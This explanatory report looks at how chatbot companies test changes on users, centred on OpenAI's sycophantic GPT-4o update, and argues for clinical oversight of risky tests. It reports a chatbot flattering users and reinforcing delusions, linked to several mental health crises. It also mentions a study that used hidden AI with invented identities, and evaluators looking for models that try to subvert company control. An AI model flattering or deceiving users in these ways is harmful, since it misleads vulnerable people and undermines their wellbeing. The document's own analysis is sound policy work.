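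OpenAI expected users to find the change subtle, so it did not announce it in advance. The Georgetown brief raises the question of how the company later informed the people who had received such replies. Everyone got the update, so there was no comparison group for measuring its effect on them.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues at the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They reported that several candidate models had reached the A/B test. Users preferred the replies of the winner, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

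Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees told the reporters that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy.

The rollback did not solve the problem either, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report this, and that OpenAI kept that version partly because it had improved at maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show what the update caused, but they do show that a company learns little from an A/B test that only measures which version users prefer.

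### Why the best-liked version can be the most harmful

When a company runs an A/B test to find which version of its chatbot users like more, it rewards agreeableness as well as usefulness. Suppose that users' ratings equal a version's usefulness plus half its agreeableness, each on a scale of 0 to 10. A version with 7 for usefulness and 4 for agreeableness gets a rating of 9. Another, with 6 for usefulness and 8 for agreeableness, gets 10, so the company releases it even though it is less useful. If the company tests several candidates each time and always keeps the favourite, its chatbot may become a little more agreeable with every update.

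OpenAI's test also had another weakness. The company judged its A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings, and it had just trained the model partly on those ratings. If they had taught the model to flatter users, using them again in the test would make the flattery look like an improvement.

The number of users who return each day is even less suited to detecting this harm. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version and 51,000 of them return each day, compared with 50,000 for the old version. If ten of those 51,000 are becoming deluded and talk to the chatbot all night, they count as successes. If all ten end up in hospital and stop using it, the total falls to 50,990, which is still 990 more than for the old version.

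Ratings also depend on what people know when they give them. Koko's users rated AI-assisted messages higher than messages written by people alone. But according to Morris's account, summarised by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the support "didn't work" once users learned that an AI had written the messages. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. People in the A/B test liked the new version, but after the release many users complained at once that it was absurdly flattering. Compliments are probably easier to doubt once people see that others received the same ones.

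User feedback is still useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and complaints after the release led to the rollback within days. But a company also needs measures that do not depend on the user's approval, such as whether the chatbot endorses statements known to be false. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about it block a release even when the A/B test results are good. It also planned to let volunteers try new models early, but this will help less if the volunteers also enjoy flattery.

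The commercial pressure remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, after OpenAI had released a less validating model, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026.

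### Which complaint applies to which case

Critics of these experiments often make several complaints at once. Separating the complaints helps because an experiment can have one fault without another.

| Case | Consent | Outside review | Intended harm | Deception | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Only the general data policy | None before the experiment | Disputed | Hid posts without saying so | Scientific journal |
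| OkCupid | None described | None described | No, but some people may have missed a match | False scores, corrected afterwards for at least some users | Company blog |
| Koko | Disputed | No ethics committee | No, it was meant to help | Disputed | Twitter |
| Zurich | None | University committee, whose advice the team did not fully follow | No | Invented identities and hidden AI | Draft, then withdrawn |
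| GPT-4o | None described for the A/B test or the release | None described | No | Change not announced in advance | Company's account of the failure |

The hardest complaint to judge against Facebook is that it intended harm. Kramer later said the company wanted to test a common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. If the worry was justified, hiding those posts would help. If emotions were contagious instead, hiding them would make people slightly less happy. The researchers may not have wanted anyone to feel worse, but their hypothesis predicted that one group would.

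A trial of an agreeable chatbot has the same feature, but the harm is more serious. A company can cause that harm without intending to, as OpenAI may have done with its GPT-4o update, and good intentions do not protect the user. But researchers who expect harm can warn people and prepare for it, so they have less excuse for skipping consent and outside review.

Deception makes the lack of consent worse, since users who are misled are even less able to protect themselves. The complaint about publication is the weakest, because if an experiment was wrong, it was wrong when the users were exposed, and publishing it lets other people find the faults. The one good reason for journals to object is that accepting any data a company has already collected lets academics avoid ethics review by having a company run the experiment.

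### How far the defence of Facebook extends

Yarkoni defended the experiment partly because it was mild. Its effects were tiny, and Facebook removed posts rather than adding any designed to upset people. An ordinary feed already contains news of deaths and divorces, so he thought the experiment added no meaningful risk. One of his readers replied that nobody knew the effects would be small until the experiment was over, and asked what it might have done to someone considering suicide. Yarkoni answered that no study could count as minimal risk by this standard, and that committees should consider likely harms rather than every conceivable one.

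He is probably right about Facebook, but his argument is much weaker for a more agreeable chatbot, which writes new content for one person and responds to that person's private beliefs. The case reports also make severe harm more than a remote possibility, although they do not prove that chatbots caused it.

He also argued that the News Feed had always been artificial. Facebook decides what every user sees, and companies constantly run experiments to sell more advertising, so he found it odd to object to one with a scientific purpose. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for the related habit of objecting to a comparison of two versions but not to a company imposing either one on everybody. This fairly challenges anyone who accepts the GPT-4o release but would forbid a trial of the same model. It doesn't show that either is acceptable, because a company's power to change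 a product at any time is not evidence that each change is safe.

Yarkoni had assumed that most people knew about these experiments, but after reading the reactions he wrote that he had been "very clearly" wrong, since many users were astonished to learn of them. Their surprise weakens any argument that users accept testing as a normal part of using a website. Yarkoni also said that the researchers acted unethically if the study began outside Facebook and they deliberately avoided ethics review, though he did not think the evidence showed this had happened.

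His strongest argument was that Facebook would keep experimenting despite the criticism but publish less, so outsiders could neither learn from the results nor object to them. The bioethicist Eric Meslin gave the same warning in Relias Media's *Special Report*. *Bit by Bit* notes that some observers think this has happened, and that companies still run such experiments but no longer talk about them. OpenAI disclosed more about the GPT-4o update than many companies would have, but its account does not say how many people were in the A/B test, how long it lasted or whether any of them came to harm.

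## Whether platform-scale experiments need clinical oversight

No US law required OpenAI to show an outsider its plan for testing the GPT-4o update, so the company could decide how much to reveal about the test. If a university team had wanted to give the same model to 200 volunteers, its ethics committee would have asked about screening, consent and what would happen if somebody became ill. A test on several million users raises the same questions. Clinical oversight would mean that clinicians help plan such a test, review what happens to users and can have it stopped. The main worry about requiring oversight is that companies would release changes with less testing.

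### Where the law reaches companies

The Common Rule does not normally cover companies that pay for their own tests, according to *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*, the Social Security Administration's copy of the rule's opening section. The rule also covers only "research", which it defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that compares two versions of a product just to choose one can say that it is improving the product. Publishing the results weakens that defence, which unfortunately gives the company a reason to keep them private.

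Maryland has a wider law. *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, as published by FindLaw, requires anyone who does research on people there to follow the federal rules, even where those rules would not otherwise apply. According to the Maryland Attorney General, the law took effect in 2002 and applies regardless of who pays for the research. Ethics committees must show their minutes, minus the confidential parts, to anyone who asks, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful research. According to Justia's *Maryland Health*, a 2005 copy of the enforcement section, the Attorney General may not sue if a federal agency has already decided that no investigation is warranted.

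In 2014 the law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry asked Maryland's Attorney General to enforce the state's research law against Facebook and OkCupid. Any large random sample of American users will include people in Maryland, so the law could cover most big tests. But Maryland uses the federal rules, so a company can still argue that a product test is not research. It might also argue that it conducts its tests in California, wherever the users live. Until a court settles these points, users cannot count on the law to protect them.

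The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. An opinion piece in Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that wellness chatbots do not meet this definition, and that registering one would cost $11,423 a year, not counting paperwork. The FDA distinguishes software that is not a device, low-risk functions that it chooses not to regulate, and devices that need its review before they go on sale. In January 2026 it updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products, and the law firm Foley & Lardner described the update as relaxing restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no generative AI device that the FDA had authorised for sale.

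Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* points out that general-purpose chatbots regularly function as mental health tools. A company that tests a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs an ethics committee's approval, because the FDA's rules on clinical studies apply regardless of who funds them. When the FDA's advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for depression, they hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. But a depressed person can have the same conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, and its maker can change how it replies without anyone else's approval.

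The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI system in the EU. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The distortion must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The technique has to be purposeful, but the company need not have meant to distort anyone's behaviour. A company that made its chatbot flattering by accident could probably escape the ban, but its defence would be weaker if it did so to keep people talking. Because a delusion is a belief rather than a decision, a regulator would also have to point to something the user then did, such as stopping her medication.

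The AI Act has separate rules for testing high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on the public before release. The company needs a regulator's approval and each participant's informed consent, and the test may last six months, with one extension of the same length. An ordinary chatbot is not on the high-risk list, so a company can A/B test its agreeableness without meeting these conditions. Most of the Act's remaining rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems.

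The American bill closest to the problem was the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act, which several senators introduced in 2019 and again in 2023. According to *Warner, Fischer Lead Bipartisan Reintroduction of Legislation to Ban Manipulative 'Dark Patterns'* (2023), from Senator Mark Warner's office, it would have required large platforms to get users' consent for certain kinds of research and banned features that lead children and teenagers to use a product compulsively. AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI legislation, also lists independent review boards and enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, among the bill's provisions, and marks the bill as defunct.

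The 2019 version covered behavioural and psychological research on services with more than 100 million users. Almost every A/B test studies behaviour in some sense, so a platform might have had to ask for consent thousands of times a year. No review board could have examined that many tests properly. A workable law has to single out the few tests that could make someone ill.

### The A/B illusion

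Michelle Meyer argues that it makes little sense to single out tests for oversight. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she named the A/B illusion, in which people notice the risk, the uncertainty and the company's power over its users when a company compares A with B, but overlook all three when it imposes A on everyone. She and the psychologist Christopher Chabris explained the illusion to a wider audience in a newspaper article, *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*. They point out that nobody knew how Facebook would affect people's moods when it started, and that OkCupid began by matching people with an untested algorithm.

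The argument against requiring approval for a test assumes that a company may give either of two versions of its product to everyone without special permission. A test gives each user one of those versions, so no one receives anything the company couldn't have given them anyway. The test also produces knowledge, which a release without a comparison does not. Requiring approval only for the test would therefore discourage the better option.

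In 2019 Meyer, Chabris and their colleagues reported 16 experiments, with 5,873 people, that tested whether the illusion exists. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety steps. Some participants judged a plan to print the steps on every doctor's badge, others judged a plan to hang them on posters, and a third group judged a plan to assign patients at random to one or the other and see which worked better. Across a range of scenarios, people often found the comparison inappropriate even though they accepted either policy for everyone. People with more education and scientific knowledge objected just as much, as did professionals in the relevant field.

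Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn replied that the averages could mislead. Suppose Ann rates the badges 5 out of 5 and the posters 2, while Bob rates the badges 2 and the posters 5. Each policy averages 3.5. If Ann and Bob both judge an experiment comparing the two by the policy they like least, the experiment averages only 2, even though neither person objects to experiments. In six studies about companies, Mislavsky and his colleagues found that people disliked an experiment no more than they disliked the worst policy in it.

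Meyer's team answered in 2020 with five more studies, in which each of 1,955 people judged both policies and the experiment. Many approved of both policies but disapproved of the experiment. The illusion therefore seems real, although the averages in the first experiments could not prove it.

For a chatbot trial, it matters more that both teams' results allow for reasonable objections. Few people object to a poster of safety steps, but many objected to GPT-4o's flattery once that version reached everyone. If people would object to a company releasing a version to all users, their objection to testing it may simply be an objection to that version.

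The weakest premise is that the company may impose either version on everyone. US law largely allows this, but the moral claim assumes what is in dispute, because releasing a much more agreeable chatbot to hundreds of millions of people may itself be wrong. If so, Meyer's comparison is a reason to examine releases as well as tests. The premise about knowledge can also be false. OpenAI, for instance, learned almost nothing about harm from its A/B test of the GPT-4o update.

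### What happens if companies test less

The fear of discouraging tests is still serious. If an agreeable chatbot tripled the risk of a first psychotic episode, a two-week test on five million users would cause about 100 additional cases, by the earlier calculation. Releasing it to 500 million people without a test would cause about 10,000 in the same time. A rule that covered only randomised tests would reward the company for skipping the test.

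The obvious remedy is to apply the rule to the change itself, whether the company tests it on some users or releases it to all of them at once. A company would then gain nothing by skipping the test, and a good test would be its best evidence that the release is safe.

Clinical review would still take money and time. If a company runs 5,000 tests a year and 1% of them need clinicians, it would need about one review a week. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that, but a start-up might struggle, and small companies make some of the most affectionate companion chatbots. These companies could share a review board, as small hospitals do with ethics committees. Changes meant to protect people need a faster route, because delay matters most for them.

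### Why a large test is different

The first argument for clinical oversight is the number of users involved. In a two-week test with five million users, about 50 will have a first psychotic episode even if the new version is harmless. The company has to be able to distinguish those cases from any that the new version causes, and to help everyone affected, whatever the cause.

Only a very large test could detect a rise in psychosis, and this is a good argument against banning large tests. But a company running one will learn whether psychosis has risen only if someone finds the cases and identifies them correctly, which is a clinical task.

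The company also cannot screen its users as a clinic would, because it does not know whose mother has schizophrenia or who stopped taking an antipsychotic last month. It could try to infer this from users' conversations, but many would object to that more than to the test. At the rate OpenAI estimates, about 3,500 of the five million users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania during the first week of the test.

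A simpler precaution is to keep anyone whose recent messages suggest psychosis or mania on the existing version. That would protect some of the people at greatest risk, but the experiment's results would not apply to those excluded. The company should therefore keep them on the existing version after the release too, until it has evidence that the new one is safe for them.

A chatbot company may also benefit financially from harmful use, since all-night conversations can improve its engagement figures. Drug companies profit from the products they test too, but side effects do not normally improve their figures. Lawsuits and bad publicity give companies reason to avoid severe harm, but these usually come months after the test, whereas engagement figures are available the next morning.

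None of this proves that agreeable chatbots cause psychosis, so a general requirement for clinical oversight may be premature. The requirement should therefore be narrow, but the decision still shouldn't be left to the people who benefit from the riskier version, especially when their own test could help settle whether it causes harm.

### What the clinicians would do

Companies already take clinical advice. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 170 mental health experts had helped it improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Clinicians overseeing an experiment would have a larger role, because they would see the effects on users and have some power over how the experiment proceeds.

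Clinicians should join while the company is still designing the test. An engineer might plan to measure ratings, return visits and the number of messages, while a psychiatrist would want to know whether people were sleeping less, growing more certain of an unusual belief or talking about stopping a medication.

During the test, clinicians would review possible cases. If software flags 3,500 users a week and each conversation takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take about 25 people working full time. Clinicians could instead read a sample of 300 flagged conversations from each version, without knowing which version the user had. That would take about 150 hours. If 20% of the flagged conversations on the old version showed real signs of illness, this sample would give about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% on the new one.

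The company also has to consider how many users the software flags. If flags rise from 500 a day to 600 and clinicians judge 20% to be genuine in both versions, the number of people who seem ill has still risen from 100 a day to 120.

Case review intrudes on users' privacy, because they have not agreed to let a clinician read their conversations, and a long conversation can identify someone even without a name. This is another reason to ask for consent in the riskier tests.

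Clinicians who find someone in danger need a way to help. A company may know little more about a user than an email address, so it often cannot send help to the user's home. It can stop the chatbot from reinforcing the user's delusion, show the phone number of a local crisis service, and have a trained person offer to talk. It could also let users name an emergency contact in their settings while they are well.

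Reviewers outside the product team must be able to stop the test, and they should be able to return everyone to the old version immediately. A monitoring board's usual power to recommend stopping is too weak when users do not know they are in a test and cannot leave it. The company could appeal, but the test should stay off until the appeal is decided.

### Who could review the tests

Many companies would prefer to review their own tests. In 2016 Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva described the process Facebook set up after the News Feed dispute. Trained managers looked at each research proposal and sent the more sensitive ones to a standing group of five employees. A panel like this is quick and knows the product. But its members work for the company whose test they are judging, and outsiders cannot see which proposals never reached the panel.

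The law professor Ryan Calo had suggested something similar in 2013, before the Facebook dispute. His consumer subject review boards would apply the principles of research ethics to companies' studies of their own customers. The members would be employees with varied training who would follow rules set in advance. This improves on an informal panel because outsiders could check a decision against the rules. It does less to make the reviewers independent, since the company would still employ them.

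An outside ethics committee is more independent than an internal one, and commercial committees already review drug trials for companies that don't have their own. But they charge a fee, so a company might look for a lenient one, and most know little about A/B tests. A committee that takes six weeks to review each plan would also be too slow for a product that changes every few days. It could instead approve one plan for a whole type of test, with limits on the dose, the number of users and the duration. The company would then need further approval only to exceed those limits.

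In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI accepted a different kind of outsider, evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA that the six METR researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic likens them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can make them remove customer data and a few other kinds of information.

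OpenAI gave four organisations narrower access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

These evaluators mostly study whether the models are dangerous, and none of their published remits mentions experiments on users. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI describing the work as covering "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will look for attempts by models to subvert the company's control over them. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is formally broader, covering the company's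 risks, incidents and practices, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about AI that speeds up AI research.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest, because Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. They will read transcripts from training and evaluation, but do not expect to follow what happens to users. They are not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal, so they could not warn the public about a worrying model before its release, though they can report it to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

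Embedded evaluators would still be useful if the companies widened their remit. An outside committee sees only the plans a company sends it, but evaluators with access to the list of running tests could notice one the company should have sent. The most practical arrangement is probably for a company panel to sort the tests by risk, an outside committee with clinicians to review the risky ones, and embedded evaluators to check the sorting.

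### Five changes to a chatbot

The panel needs a rule for which tests go to the clinicians. A rule based on size alone would be poor, because clinicians would review every large test of a button change but not a small test of a dangerous chatbot. A rule based on the company's intent would be no better, because OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o more sycophantic, so clinicians would not have reviewed that update.

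The company should measure what a change does before any user sees it. It can run the new version through long simulated conversations and compare its agreeableness with the current version's. It should also check for other behaviour seen in the case reports, such as claims to be conscious. A clear rise in any of these should trigger clinical review, whatever the company intended. A change that could plausibly worsen delusions in ways that simulations cannot measure should also trigger review.

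How much protection a test needs can then depend on its size. If a new version doubled the risk of a first psychotic episode, a company would expect about one additional case per 195,000 user-weeks, or roughly 100,000 people using it for two weeks. For a larger test, the company should have the full system of case review and referral in place before the test starts.

The table applies these triggers to five changes.

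| Change | Check before users see it | Who reviews it | What users are asked or told |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | Whether it could prolong sessions | Product team | General notice |
| Warmer tone | Agreeableness, claims of feelings | Company panel with a clinician | Notice and a way to opt out |
| Agreeableness raised for engagement | Agreeableness, replies to delusional users | Outside committee with clinicians | Individual consent |
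| Agreeableness lowered for safety | Coldness, abrupt changes of manner | Company panel with a clinician, within days | Notice of the change |
| Memory switched on | Replies when an old false belief comes up again | Outside committee with clinicians | Individual consent |

Most layout changes don't need clinical oversight. Changes that keep people in a conversation longer do, such as removing a reminder to take a break or suggesting another question whenever the user is about to stop. These changes increase users' exposure to the chatbot even though its replies stay the same.

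A model can become more agreeable as its tone becomes warmer, as happened with the model that Kirk and colleagues steered. If the company's checks find that agreeableness has increased, the company should treat the test like the one in the next row. If only the tone has changed, a clinician can approve a modest test and read a sample of conversations.

Experiments that make a chatbot more agreeable to increase engagement have the weakest justification, because users bear the risk while the company gets most of the benefit. The fact that some users may enjoy the flattery doesn't justify giving it to people who haven't asked for it. The company should have to recruit volunteers and tell them about the risk, and a committee would often be right to refuse approval. A company that objects to these conditions can instead test whether a more useful chatbot keeps people just as interested.

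Lowering agreeableness is different because delay can do harm. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days, and waiting for a six-week committee review would have left the flattering version in place for longer. A company should be free to reverse a harmful change at once and report it afterwards. If it wants to compare the current version with a less agreeable one, a clinician should check the plan quickly. Her main concern would be how a sudden change affects people who are attached to the chatbot, so she might ask for smaller steps and extra support for heavy users.

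Memory is the hardest of the five to classify. It could make a chatbot safer, for example by helping it detect that someone has not slept for three nights. It could also lead the chatbot to repeat, as an established fact about the user, a false idea she had begun to doubt the day before. The case reports cannot separate the effect of memory from that of the sycophantic update, but in *DelusionEval*, chatbots more often failed to discourage self-harm when they had access to hundreds of earlier messages.

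The company would also learn little from a two-week test, because the chatbot's memory would still be nearly empty for many users. The test would have to run for months, and the difference between the arms would grow as the memory filled. Clinicians should therefore review cases throughout and look for a rise in cases late in the test. They should also decide in advance what happens to the stored memories of someone who becomes deluded. Switching off the feature may not be enough if the chatbot can still read a summary that describes the delusion as true.
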